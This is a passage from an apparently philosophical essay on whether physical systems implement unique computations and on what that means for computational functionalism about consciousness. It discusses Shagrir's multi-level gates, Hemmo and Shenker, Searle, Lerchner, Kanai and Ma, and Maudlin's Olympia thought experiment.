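Jones told Nyman that physicalists would be in trouble if one physical system could carry out more than one computation. A single logic gate can carry out two. Suppose a gate has two input wires and one output wire, each at either a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high means 0 and low means 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. Chalmers's requirements allow both mappings, because each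 is reliable, covers every possible input and assigns each digit to its own wire.

In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) counts eight ways to read a device like this, because we can label each input and the output either way. Four are versions of AND and four are versions of OR, differing in which inputs are reversed. He concludes that a computer cannot even think unambiguously of a number, because a different labelling of its bits would give a different number.

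A functionalist can reasonably reply that the labels 0 and 1 are not part of any causal role. Without them, AND and OR are the same pattern, in which the output takes one of its two states only when each input is in one particular state. If pain is a pattern of causes and effects, changing the labels does not change it.

Stoica also allows more drastic relabellings, like those in encryption, which scramble whole strings of bits. He defends them by arguing that a machine's internal structure is irrelevant to what it computes, since computers with very different structures can simulate one another. Chalmers's requirement of separate components conflicts with this view and would exclude many such relabellings. Computer scientists may not need the requirement, but someone who thinks consciousness depends on how a brain's parts interact has a reason to accept it.

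### Shagrir's three-level device

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate that computes AND or OR depending on how we group its voltages. The gate has three levels: high (7 to 10 volts), medium (4 to 6) and low (0 to 3). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It computes AND if we count only high as 1 and the other two levels as 0, and OR if we count only low as 0 and the other two as 1. Relabelling does not explain away this difference, because the two readings group the voltages differently.

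| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Only low counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Here the two computations group the physical states differently. Each puts neighbouring voltages together, as engineers do in ordinary chips, so neither grouping is arbitrary like Putnam's. The gate also seems to pass Anderson and Piccinini's test. If we count only high as 1, for example, then once we know an input isn't high, learning whether it is medium or low doesn't help us predict whether the output will be 1.

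Shagrir adds a second gate, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Both gates receive the same two inputs. If only high counts as 1, the pair adds two binary digits. Given two high inputs, the first gate produces 1 and the second produces 0, giving 10, which is binary for two. If only low counts as 0, both gates compute OR, so the same two high inputs produce 1 and 1. No renaming turns one computation into the other, because the adder has three possible results and the pair of OR gates has only two.

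He describes another gate that computes AND on both groupings. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if either is low, and medium otherwise. When both inputs are medium, the gate takes 0 and 0 to 0 on one grouping, and 1 and 1 to 1 on the other. The same wires therefore perform the same computation twice, with the gate in a different computational state on each grouping.

Shagrir says that for any combinatorial-state automaton, engineers could probably build a system that also implements a different one with the same number of gates. But the second automaton may be much less interesting than the first. For example, no three-level gate can turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 on both groupings. A medium input counts as 0 on the first grouping, so the output would have to be high, but it counts as 1 on the second, so the output would have to be low. A gate that reverses digits on the first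 grouping either always produces 1 on the second, or turns 1 into 0 when the input is high but leaves it as 1 when the input is medium, in which case it doesn't compute any function of the digits. Practical computers reverse digits constantly, so a three-level laptop could run a word processor on one grouping while many of its gates did nothing useful on the other.

### The many-minds problem

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that this multiplicity comes from physics itself. At any moment a system is in one microstate, which includes the precise condition of all its particles. A measuring device responds only to some aspect of the microstate, such as volume or voltage, that many other microstates share. Because the possible microstates form a continuous range, there are infinitely many ways to sort them into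 groups. Statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, uses such groups to explain regularities like the behaviour of gases. Each regularity depends on a match between how the microstate changes and how we sort the microstates.

Hemmo and Shenker think that implementing a computation is a match of the same kind. A laptop's microstate changes according to the laws of physics, and those changes amount to running a program if we sort the microstates into 1s and 0s in a suitable way. The changes do not determine how we sort the microstates, so some systems implement several computations during a single physical process. This result, called the multiple-computations theorem, is weaker than Putnam's theorem. They think it holds under any of the usual definitions of implementation, and Shagrir's gates support their view.

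If a mind is a computation that a brain implements, and the brain implements several computations, one person might have several minds. Hemmo and Shenker call this the many-minds problem. They mean that several complete minds might each occupy the whole brain, not that one part of the brain sees while another plans, which nobody finds troubling. This seems to conflict with experience, since each of us appears to have just one mind. Stoica also thinks that computationalists must either accept many contradictory minds in one system or give up the claim that thinking is computation. He argues on grounds of probability that human minds aren't ambiguous in this way.

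The theorem alone does not show that anyone has two minds. Everything implements some trivial computations, such as that of a one-state machine, and computational functionalists don't claim that those are enough for a mind. Their view would face a problem only if a brain implemented two computations that were both complex enough in the right way. Nobody has shown that a human brain does this, and the three-level gates suggest that a second computation could be much simpler than the first.

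Experience does not clearly count against many minds either. If Anna's brain contained two minds that were unaware of each other, each would think it was the only one. Chalmers accepts that one object can have two minds. He expects this of a powerful computer running two suitable AI programs at once, and suggests ascribing a mind to a system together with an automaton it implements, not to the system alone. His position is consistent but uncomfortable, because an anaesthetist who had stopped the pain that Anna could report might have to wonder whether another mind in her brain was still in pain.

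### Whether the physics or the computation does the selecting

Hemmo and Shenker look for a physical fact that picks out one computation. An obvious candidate is the system's interaction with its surroundings, which is the basis of computational externalism. Suppose thermometers in two rooms supply the inputs to Shagrir's first gate, with high voltage for hot, medium for mild and low for cold. If we connect the output to a fan that starts only at high voltage, medium and low voltage have the same effect, so the gate is apparently computing AND. If we instead connect the output to a heater that starts only at low voltage, the gate is apparently computing OR.

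But we could connect both the fan and the heater. Then the surroundings respond to both groupings, and we still have two computations. Hemmo and Shenker argue that this is normal, because a system interacts with its surroundings in several ways at once, for example through gravity and electromagnetism. We would have to decide which interaction mattered, and bringing in wider surroundings would raise the same question again. A human observer cannot stop this regress by looking at the machine, because the observer's brain also has many aspects, which interact with different aspects of the machine.

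They propose to stop the regress with type physicalism. One of the many aspects of Anna's brain is identical with her experience, whatever her surroundings. If she sees a laptop as running a word processor, that is because this aspect of her brain is correlated with a particular aspect of the laptop. Her brain implements other computations, but they are not her mind.

In this solution, the computation we ascribe to the mind follows from a physical aspect of the brain. Hemmo and Shenker call the computational description "secondary and not essential", though we may use it if it is convenient. Computation therefore loses its constitutive role, and it isn't much use for classification either, because they also reject multiple realizability. A silicon system that ran the same program as Anna's brain would share her pain only if it also shared the relevant physical aspect.

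It is less clear that physics determines which aspect is chosen. On their own account, all aspects of a microstate are equally real, and nothing in physics marks one as special. The chosen aspect is special only in that it is identical with experience. A computational functionalist can likewise claim that only one of the computations Anna's brain implements is identical with her experience.

Hemmo and Shenker would reject the parallel. They argue that if physically different states can realize the same mental state, nothing physical about each one makes it a case of that mental state, so something non-physical must. This is doubtful for computations. The laptop and the cogwheels are made of different things, but the topic-neutral description of a bubble sort is true of each because of its physical parts and how they affect one another. Someone who knew all the physical facts about either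 machine could work out that it was sorting. So computational functionalists can make their own identity claim without adding anything non-physical. They still have to say which computation is the conscious one and why, but type physicalists have to answer the same question about aspects of the brain.

### Piccinini's mechanistic account

Piccinini instead appeals to what a mechanism is for. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a heart do. The system's function is to process states, such as voltages, by a rule that depends only on differences between those states, not on what they are made of. A rock does not compute because its parts have no functions, and a stomach does not because its functions depend on the chemistry of food.

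This account allows for mistakes, which the topic-neutral description of sorting left out. If a faulty chip makes a laptop stop sorting at 1, 3, 2, 4, Piccinini can say the laptop has failed to do what it is for, whereas on Chalmers's account it has only carried out a different computation.

Functions can also help decide between AND and OR. If Shagrir's pair of gates belongs to an adding machine, its job is to distinguish high voltages from the rest, and it doesn't matter that the pair also implements two OR gates. Functions help less with the gate that controls both a fan and a heater, since that gate has two jobs. But appealing to functions narrows the choice more than Chalmers's requirements do.

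How much Piccinini's account weakens computational functionalism depends on where functions come from. A laptop gets them from its designers, and one might say that a brain gets them from natural selection. In that case, if an exact duplicate of Anna formed by chance, its brain would have no functions and would compute nothing. If pain is a computation, the duplicate would feel none, even if it scraped its knee and winced. One could instead say that a part's function is whatever it now contributes to the organism's survival. The duplicate could then feel pain, but whether it did would depend partly on how its brain helped it survive in its surroundings. Schwitzgebel's complaint that Lewis makes pain depend on things outside the person applies to this view too. On either view, a functionalist who adopts Piccinini's account can no longer say that the right causal organisation is enough for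 consciousness.

### Semantic accounts

On semantic accounts, a physical state takes part in a computation only if it represents something. Shagrir defends such a view by considering how we classify machines. If we use his pair of gates to add numbers, we count it as doing the same computation as any other adder, even one that does not also implement two OR gates. If we later use the pair for a task that depends on the OR gates, we classify it differently, although nothing inside it has changed. He concludes that something besides the implemented automata determines what the pair is computing, and argues that this other factor is what the states represent. He does not deny that the pair physically implements both automata the whole time.

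The main problem for a computational functionalist is that a theory of the mind would first need a theory of representation. If voltages represent numbers only because people interpret them that way, computation cannot explain how people come to have minds. Similarly, Chalmers keeps meaning out of his definition of implementation because he thinks we understand meaning too poorly to base a theory of anything else on it.

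Some philosophers try to explain representation in physical terms, for instance by saying that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. This does not obviously settle whether the gate connected to the thermometers computes AND or OR, because its medium voltage correlates equally with the rooms not both being hot and with their not both being cold. Other philosophers think that ascribing meanings to states is only a useful way of predicting what a system will do. If so, which computation a brain performs, and therefore whether it is conscious, might depend on what somebody found useful.

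Representation may also depend on things outside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two physically identical systems, one surrounded by water and the other by a different liquid that looks like water. Externalists about meaning say that the same internal state represents water in the first system and the other liquid in the second, so the two systems are in different computational states. If pain were a computation in this sense, two people with identical brains could differ in whether they were in pain. This is compatible with physicalism, because their surroundings differ physically, but few functionalists would accept it.

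Shagrir points out that functionalists can avoid these problems by saying that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, whatever its states represent and whether or not he would call it the system's computation. They would then not need meanings to pick out a single computation. But they would have to agree with Chalmers that a brain implementing two such automata would have two minds.

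## Whether computation exists only relative to an observer

Chalmers and Piccinini try to say which physical facts make something a computer. Searle thought no such definition could succeed, however strict. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he argued that computers manipulate symbols according to their form, or syntax, and that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. On his view, a voltage is a 1 only because the people who build and use the machine treat it as one.

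Searle's 1990 argument goes further than his better-known Chinese room argument of 1980. In the Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for answering Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. The answers make sense to Chinese speakers, but the person understands none of them, so Searle concluded that syntax is not enough for meaning. In 1990 he added that syntax itself exists only relative to users. He accepted that a definition of computation that includes causes and what would have happened with other inputs might rule out his example of a wall running a word processor. He thought this would not help, because even a well-built computer has symbols only relative to someone.

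If Searle is right, Anna's pain cannot consist in a computation, because her knee hurts whether or not anyone interprets her brain. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, support him with the example of a chess program that could also control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with each square of the board assigned to a lamp. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. The example shows that playing chess depends on use. But the machine goes through the same pattern of changes in both cases, and only that pattern matters to a functionalist about pain.

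### Schweizer's compromise

Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, agrees with Searle that computation depends on an observer, but tries to save part of the computational theory of mind. He accepts the simple mapping account of implementation. He thinks two interpretations of one machine are enough to show that there is no objective fact about which computation it performs, so he does not need Putnam's claim that a rock implements every automaton. He compares computers with tables. It may be an objective matter whether something meets our criteria for a table, but the criteria come from human practices.

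Two good interpretations of a machine show that its computation is relative to an observer only if the interpretations conflict. Chalmers would say that the machine performs both computations, and Schweizer gives no separate reason to think it can't.

Schweizer's objections to Chalmers's stricter definition are more interesting. To adapt one of his examples, suppose a person sorting cards has nine comparisons to make, tosses a coin before each one, and follows the rule only if it lands heads. There is a 1 in 512 chance that every toss lands heads and the person goes through exactly the steps of a bubble sort. Schweizer would count this as performing the computation, although nothing guaranteed that each step would follow the last. He also points out that a pocket calculator limited to six digits cannot add a million and a million. No physical machine can handle every input that an ideal Turing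 machine can, so he thinks any rule about how many inputs it must handle is arbitrary. Chalmers can answer that his definition also covers machines with a finite number of states, and the calculator can implement one of those completely.

Schweizer then rejects the thesis that running the right program is enough for a mind. He asks how implementing a procedure could turn insentient matter into a thinking thing. He is writing about minds in general, but his rejection also covers computational functionalism about pain, the view that running the right program is enough for pain.

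Schweizer keeps a more modest theory about beliefs and desires. Neuroscientists might find that some brain states work like sentences in an inner language, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed. Anna's belief that it is raining and her desire to stay dry would then be two such sentences, which together lead her to pick up an umbrella. This interpretation would have to fit what is known about the brain and predict new behaviour and new brain states. Schweizer would answer "Yes, and so what?" to a critic who says that a bucket of water could be interpreted as having the same inner language.

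On this view, computation would still help explain beliefs, but it would not constitute anything. This compromise suits beliefs better than pains. Whether Anna believes that it will rain may depend partly on which interpretation best predicts what she does, but her knee can hurt even if no interpretation is useful.

### Lerchner's argument

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, turns the point about observers into an argument that computation could never produce experience. Google DeepMind, the AI company where he works, lists the paper on its own site with the date 10 March 2026. In a disclaimer, Lerchner says that the conclusions are his own and do not necessarily reflect his employer's views. His argument runs roughly as follows:

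1. At the scale of brains and computers, physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously.
2. Computation operates on symbols from a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1.
3. Physics does not supply the alphabet. Someone has to treat a whole range of voltages as one symbol.
4. Only an agent that already has experiences can do this.
5. So computation presupposes experience and cannot produce it.

Lerchner's fourth premise rests on a theory of concepts. He says that someone acquires the concept of red by having many experiences of red things and extracting what they have in common. In his view, a program that sorts pictures by colour finds only a statistical average, which is not a concept because it does not come from experience. The agent, whom he calls a "mapmaker", then assigns physical tokens to concepts, which makes the tokens symbols. Functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation,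 which gives rise to consciousness. Lerchner thinks the order is physics, consciousness, concepts and then computation.

He illustrates the third premise with a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. We could read the series as a tune, the same tune backwards or share prices. If we divided the voltages differently, we could read it as noise. Nothing in the voltages makes one reading more correct than another.

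### Thresholds without a mapmaker

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees responds the same way to 10 degrees and 12, so it groups the two temperatures together without anyone experiencing anything. Lerchner allows for this, agreeing that a transistor can settle into a stable state by itself. He calls this discretization and distinguishes it from alphabetization, the assignment of such states to symbols. He says that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event but makes no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker has made the two voltages count as the same.

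Lerchner's mapmaker treats slightly different voltages as the same, and the next transistor in the circuit also responds to them in the same way. Engineers designed the circuit to do this, but it would keep working that way if everyone who knew about it died. The mapmaker adds that a voltage stands for something, such as a number or a note. If computation requires meanings, Lerchner has a good case, and semantic accounts of computation face the same difficulty. But the topic-neutral description of a bubble sort requires no meanings.

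The tune example mostly changes the labels. It also concerns a device that runs through one fixed series, whereas the laptop must respond correctly to every row it might receive. Only the noise interpretation divides the voltages differently, as Shagrir's three-level gates allow. But those gates suggest that one machine may perform several computations, not that it performs none until someone interprets it.

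If we accept all four premises anyway, it follows that the first experiences in the universe did not come from computation. But people with experiences built the laptop, so it meets Lerchner's condition for computing, and the premises do not rule out that it has experiences of its own. And computational functionalism, the claim that the right computation is enough for consciousness, does not imply that the first conscious creatures became conscious through computation.

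To rule this out, Lerchner argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts, so what the symbols mean has no effect. This resembles Kim's exclusion argument, although Lerchner cites Kim only for the principle of causal closure. The same reasoning applies to Anna's neurons, which fire because charged particles cross their membranes. Lerchner would reply that Anna's pain is physical and so has physical effects, but a functionalist who identifies computations with physical events can say the same about computations.

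### Neurons and the mapmaker

A neuron also has a threshold and either fires or does not. Neuroscientists treat the firing, or spike, as a signal, much as engineers treat a voltage as a 1. Lerchner argues that a spike, too, is a symbol only if a mapmaker treats it as one. He therefore thinks brains are conscious because of their physical constitution, not because they compute, and he points to work that connects experience with metabolism and the way organisms maintain themselves.

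This is consistent, but it means the argument about symbols does not distinguish brains from computers, since both contain physical processes that continue whatever anyone calls them. At most, the argument shows that running a program cannot make a computer conscious. To show that the computer's circuits don't produce experience either, Lerchner needs an account of which physical processes do. He claims that we can settle the question of AI consciousness without a complete theory of consciousness, but his argument still depends on part of one.

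Lerchner also answers the objection that a mapmaker sounds like a little person in the head who reads the brain's symbols. He says the mapmaker is the whole organism, which does not choose how to divide up its surroundings. Its metabolism filters them into discrete states. This avoids the little person, but it also describes a physical process that divides continuous quantities without anyone deciding how, and Lerchner does not explain why a circuit could not do the same.

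### Simulating and instantiating

Lerchner distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it. A simulation manipulates symbols so that they track the process. To instantiate the process, a system must reproduce its physical dynamics. A computer can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. He argues that attaching cameras and arms to a computer does not turn a simulation into an instantiation, because the program still works only on numbers. Similarly, connecting a weather model to live instruments does not turn it into the atmosphere.

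He allows that an artificial system might have experiences if engineers gave it the right physical constitution, but he holds that its program would not be the reason.

The photosynthesis example resembles Chalmers's example of digestion, and it settles the matter only if pain, like digestion, does not occur when it is merely simulated. Some processes do occur when simulated. For example, a computer that simulates another computer sorting a list also sorts the list. Ma and Kanai (2026) make a similar point in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, saying that photosynthesis requires particular chemistry by definition, but whether consciousness does is an open question.

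Lerchner's other example is a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but does not release the hormones that a living heart does, so patients who have one can suffer. He takes this to show that copying an organ's function does not reproduce the organ. But the device really does pump blood. It lacks a second function, releasing hormones, which a better device might also perform. A functionalist can accept the example and conclude only that a copy of the brain would need to reproduce more than its electrical signals.

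### Objections to Lerchner and a defence

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against several critics, including Seraphina, who accuses him of arguing in a circle. The fourth premise is open to this charge because it makes experience necessary for having a concept or symbol. Bishop and Nasuto reply that computational functionalists are the ones who argue in a circle, since their only reason to call a non-biological system conscious is that it runs the right computation. This may be a fair complaint about some functionalists, but it does not answer the charge against Lerchner.

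Another critic, Chrisley, argues that even if computation is not enough for consciousness, it might still be an essential part of something that is. Driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, because the driver also needs skill and a good pit crew, but the car can still contribute to a win. Bishop and Nasuto answer that only physical processes have effects, and that "computation" is just a label for some of them, as "McLaren" is a label for part of the winning team's equipment. But Chrisley compared computation to the car itself, which the driver needs whatever it is called. Bishop and Nasuto assume that computation is like the car's name instead, which is what they need to prove.

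Bishop and Nasuto's most general argument is that a computation shared by two different machines must be a type, that types are abstract, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to the type. The same argument would apply to metabolism, but two cells that both metabolise share a type whether or not anyone has classified them. They think that consciousness requires a self-maintaining organisation in which the whole system produces and repairs its own parts, and they rely on a mathematical definition of that organisation by the biologists Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie. That organisation is also a type, so by their argument someone would have to decide which systems have it.

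Bishop and Nasuto also describe a robot that Nasuto and his colleagues built, controlled by living rat neurons in a dish. The robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. They conclude that nerve tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole animal. But neurons in a dish also lack the functional organisation of a rat's brain, so a functionalist would have expected the same result.

### Functional structure without labels

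Ma and Kanai accept that labels depend on observers and try to define computation without them, a view they call intrinsic computational functionalism. Bishop and Nasuto quote Kanai's slogan for it: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not."

Ma and Kanai argue that critics confuse three decisions that go into describing a computer:

- *Labels.* We can call a voltage "one" or a note in Beethoven's Fifth. Neither label can be wrong, because it makes no difference to what we predict the machine will do.
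- *Variables and interventions.* We have to decide where the system ends, which parts to describe and which changes to consider making to them. These decisions can be wrong. If a neuroscientist divides the brain into areas and stimulating them does not have the predicted effects, the division was a bad one.
- *Grain.* We have to decide how finely to divide the states of those parts. Ma and Kanai think that the system itself can settle this once we have made the previous decisions. One proposed measure, effective information, selects the division on which setting the present state tells us most about the next one.

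Ma and Kanai then propose two requirements for any computation that might matter to consciousness. First, it must stay the same if we rename the variables without changing how the system behaves, just as a triangle keeps its angles if we swap the names of the axes. Second, the system's parts must constrain one another in a way that affects how the system responds when someone interferes with them. The metal strip in an old thermostat meets the first requirement but not the second, because it has only one relevant variable, its temperature. A table that lists the right answer to every question also fails the second. A Hopfield network, a simple network that settles into one of several stored patterns, meets both, but Ma and Kanai do not think it is a plausible candidate for consciousness, so the requirements can rule out a system but cannot establish that it is conscious.

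### How to build a canonical structure

Kanai and Ma had also proposed a mathematical version of the idea, canonical functionalism, which they summarise and revise in a companion paper. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, start from a system with fixed inputs and outputs. For each state *x* and each finite sequence of inputs *w*, let *b*ₓ(*w*) be the output the system would give if it started in *x* and received *w*. Two states *x* and *y* count as the same functional state if

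*b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*) for every sequence *w*.

The canonical structure consists of the resulting groups of states, together with the transitions between them.

Suppose each press of a button turns a wheel a quarter turn, and a lamp is on when the wheel is in position 1 or 3 and off when it is in position 0 or 2. Any series of presses has the same effect on the lamp whether the wheel starts in position 0 or position 2, and the same is true of positions 1 and 3. So the four positions form two functional states, with the structure of an ordinary on-off switch. The lamp's responses to all possible presses determine this grouping, and we do not have to say what the lamp means. Putnam, by contrast, grouped the rock's states to fit a sequence he had already chosen.

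However, any two systems that give the same outputs for all inputs have the same canonical structure. If we counted only the finished row as output and ignored how long sorting took, a bubble sorter, a merge sorter and a machine that looked up the answer in a table would all share one. Kanai and Ma accept that this makes canonical functionalism too close to behaviourism to be a theory of consciousness.

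Their revised version also considers what would happen if we interfered with a system's internal parts, and what we would find if we inspected them. They test it on a machine with two internal variables, *x* and *y*, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input *u*, also 0 or 1, and follows two rules:

- the new *x* is the old *y*;
- the new *y* is 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and *u* is 1, and otherwise 0.

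The output is *x*. One way to build the machine uses two memory cells and overwrites them at each step. Another uses a fresh pair of components for each step, so nothing is overwritten. Both give the same outputs for any series of inputs short enough for the second machine to handle. To force *y* to stay at 1 in the first machine, we hold one cell fixed, and the output is always 1 from the next step on. In the second, we would have to fix a separate component for every step. A third machine that looked up each output might contain nothing corresponding to *y* to fix. The revised definition therefore gives the three machines different structures.

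### What follows for simulated brains

If consciousness depends only on this richer structure, then any system with the same structure as Anna's brain has the same conscious states, even if it is a computer simulation. Kanai and Ma prove this as a theorem, but they point out that it follows almost immediately from their definitions. They do not claim to have shown that consciousness depends only on this structure.

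They also do not claim that every simulation would qualify. A film of Anna's brain activity would not respond to interference as her brain does, and a file listing all the connections between her neurons would not do anything. A running simulation might qualify, depending on how its hardware and software are organised. If metabolism mattered to consciousness, the simulation would have to reproduce the relevant part of metabolism's causal organisation, and would not qualify if this were impossible. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must say what it lacks, not just that it is a simulation. This is reasonable, though their opponents can equally ask functionalists why organisation should be enough.

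No two brains match exactly, so Kanai and Ma also consider approximate copies. They further assume that the difference between two systems' experiences is at most *L* times the difference between their structures, for some fixed number *L*. If so, a close enough simulation of Anna's brain would have experiences very like hers. If a tiny molecular difference could turn pain into pleasure, the structure would have to include the molecules.

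### Choosing what to measure

The canonical structure is independent of observers only once we have fixed the inputs and outputs. If we count the wheel's position as an output along with the lamp, the on-off switch becomes a machine with four states. The revised version has the same difficulty with a system's internal parts. A lookup table has the same structure as a brain if we inspect too little. But if we inspect everything, down to the exact voltage of each component, no silicon chip has the same structure as a neuron, and computational functionalism loses multiple realizability.

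Kanai and Ma count only "admissible" interventions and measurements, those that belong to the system's own organisation. But every physical difference belongs to a system in some sense, so this criterion does not yet settle which differences to exclude. Ma and Kanai concede that they have no principle internal to the system for choosing its boundary, its variables or the interventions on them. They rightly reply that experiments can show such choices to be wrong, so the choices are not just labels.

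Experiments may still leave us with more than one choice. Both ways of dividing the voltages in Shagrir's three-level gate correctly predict what it will do when we change its inputs. We could avoid choosing by keeping all three levels, but then we would need a reason to stop at three. Different measures of the best grain may also give different answers, and Ma and Kanai say the choice between them depends on what one takes consciousness to be. A functionalist can therefore answer Searle and Lerchner by pointing to structures that exist whether or not anyone describes them, but needs a theory of consciousness as well as a definition of computation to say which of these structures is Anna's pain.

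## Whether consciousness can depend on parts of a machine that do nothing

On the stricter definitions, what a machine computes depends partly on what it would do with inputs it never receives. Chalmers requires this, as do Kanai and Ma, who say physical states must match computational ones across the whole range of inputs. So to count as running a program, a machine may need parts that stay idle during the run. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that this rules out computational functionalism, because whether someone has a toothache cannot depend on idle parts.

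### An arm that cannot see the cards

The person who sorts 4, 1, 3, 2 by hand makes nine comparisons and swaps two cards after the first, second, third and fifth. Suppose we build a mechanical arm that moves over the same pairs in the same order and makes the same four swaps, without checking the cards. The arm puts 4, 1, 3, 2 in order, but if we lay out 2, 4, 1, 3, it makes the same movements and leaves 4, 3, 1, 2. The arm is not running a bubble sort, because its movements don't depend on the cards.

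Suppose someone who knows the rule is asleep in the next room. If the cards start in any order except 4, 1, 3, 2, a bell wakes her, and she switches off the arm and does the bubble sort herself. Together, she and the arm handle every row correctly, so on the usual definition they are running a bubble sort, even when the row is 4, 1, 3, 2 and she sleeps through it. If somebody locks her door, the arm moves exactly as before, but the system can no longer handle any other row and so has stopped running the program.

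Locking a door could change whether we call this a sort, which hardly matters. But if pain is a computation, locking a door could end a pain in the same way.

### Building Olympia

Maudlin designs a machine like this for a toothache. It is a Turing machine, with a tape that stores 1s and 0s and a head that moves along the tape, reading and changing them. We can build it in five stages:

1. *Klara.* We start with a machine called Klara. According to the computational functionalist, her program is enough for a toothache when she starts with a certain tape. She can be made of anything, but Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Her tape is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough is a 1 and an empty one is a 0.
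2. *The recorded run.* We note the order in which Klara visits the troughs during the toothache, and line them up in that order. If she returns to a trough, we put a second one at that point in the row and join the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
3. *The arm.* We replace Klara with an arm that travels along the row from left to right. It fills some troughs with a hose and empties others by knocking out their plugs. It makes the same changes that Klara made, without checking any of the troughs first.
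4. *The floats.* We put a float in each trough and latch it at the level the water had when Klara got there. The arm releases each latch as it passes. If the tape is the recorded one, no float moves.
5. *The copies.* Beside each trough we put a copy of Klara, frozen in the state she was in at that step by a block of wood between her gears. A chain connects the block to the float. If the water is at the wrong level, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy of Klara then takes over, and another chain stops the arm.

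Maudlin calls the result Olympia, after a character in E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman*. He counts her as being in one of Klara's states if an unblocked copy is in that state, or if the arm is passing a trough at which Klara was in that state. By this definition, Olympia follows Klara's program whatever is on the tape. So she should have a toothache when she starts with the recorded tape, even though the only activity is an arm passing along some troughs, filling and emptying them and releasing latches.

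Finally, we hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without letting it touch them. If a float pulled out a block now, the gears would jam. The arm follows the same path as before, but Olympia is no longer running the program. Maudlin also imagines that the chains rust as we run her again and again. At some point they become too weak to pull out the blocks, and the toothache should stop, though she moves exactly as she did before.

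Maudlin says he cannot see how pulses of water could produce a toothache, but he cannot see how neurons do it either. His argument therefore does not rely on a feeling that water and clockwork are the wrong materials for a mind.

### Three claims that conflict

Maudlin argues that the following claims cannot all be true:

- *Sufficiency.* Running a certain program on a certain input is enough for a toothache.
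- *Nontriviality.* A system can have a toothache only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- *Activity.* Two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity have the same experiences while they do so.

Sufficiency implies that Olympia has a toothache before we add the pieces of metal, and activity implies that she still has it afterwards. But once the metal is in place, the arm follows a fixed course that nothing on the tape can alter, and this is not a nontrivial computation.

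Maudlin keeps the claim that consciousness depends only on a machine's physical activity, and rejects the claim that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. He thinks a computational functionalist also cannot give up the claim that a conscious system must compute something nontrivial, because computation could hardly be essential to consciousness otherwise. He allows that the right computational structure may still be necessary for consciousness.

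Maudlin's case that consciousness depends on physical activity starts from the fact that experiences happen at particular times. Someone can have a toothache at 12:05, and the whole experience is present while it lasts. Researchers can also cause a pain at that moment by stimulating part of the brain. Maudlin imagines recording every neuron in Anna's brain on two occasions and finding exactly the same pattern of firing. We would conclude that she had the same experience both times. Before concluding this, a computational functionalist would have to check whether some connection that played no part on either occasion had broken in between.

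The evidence behind this persuasive example is weaker than it looks. When researchers stimulate a brain and the patient feels pain, the rest of the brain is present and mostly working. Such experiments show that activity matters in a brain whose idle parts would respond normally, but not that the same activity would cause pain without those parts. *Re: Implementation*, a message in an internet discussion, makes the related objection that the claim about activity is probably true of human brains but is false of Olympia because of her peculiar design.

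A defender of all three claims could say that the pieces of metal change Olympia's activity because they change what would happen if a float moved. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball table. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although a ball launched differently would now go somewhere else. It would be odd to say that removing the pins changed what the first ball did.

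### Whether Olympia is computing

In *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, Barnes (1991) argues that Olympia does not compute, because in a real computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. Klara fills a trough because of what she has read on the tape, whereas Olympia's arm would fill it whatever was on the tape. If Barnes is right, Olympia is not running a program on the recorded tape even before we add the metal, so sufficiency does not imply that she has a toothache.

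Anderson and Piccinini's restriction on implementation seems to exclude Olympia too, for the same reason it excludes the rock warming in the sun. We can tell from the position of her arm how far through the run she is, but we may not be able to tell that from Klara's state alone.

But Barnes's condition depends on what we mean by a cause. While the chains are intact, the water level in each trough makes a difference to what Olympia does next, because a different level would bring in one of the copies. If causes are difference-makers, the input is a cause of her activity, and the metal stops it from being one. To exclude Olympia, Barnes needs Kim's view that causes produce their effects instead of just making a difference to them. A functionalist who answered Kim by appealing to difference-making cannot easily use this reply.

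With this condition, Barnes also concedes much of Maudlin's conclusion that a theory of mind has to consider which parts of a system act on which others, as well as what the system would do with other inputs. Someone who builds active causes into the definition of computation can still call their view "computational functionalism", but on that view a machine table no longer specifies everything that matters to consciousness.

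### Whether the arm is enough

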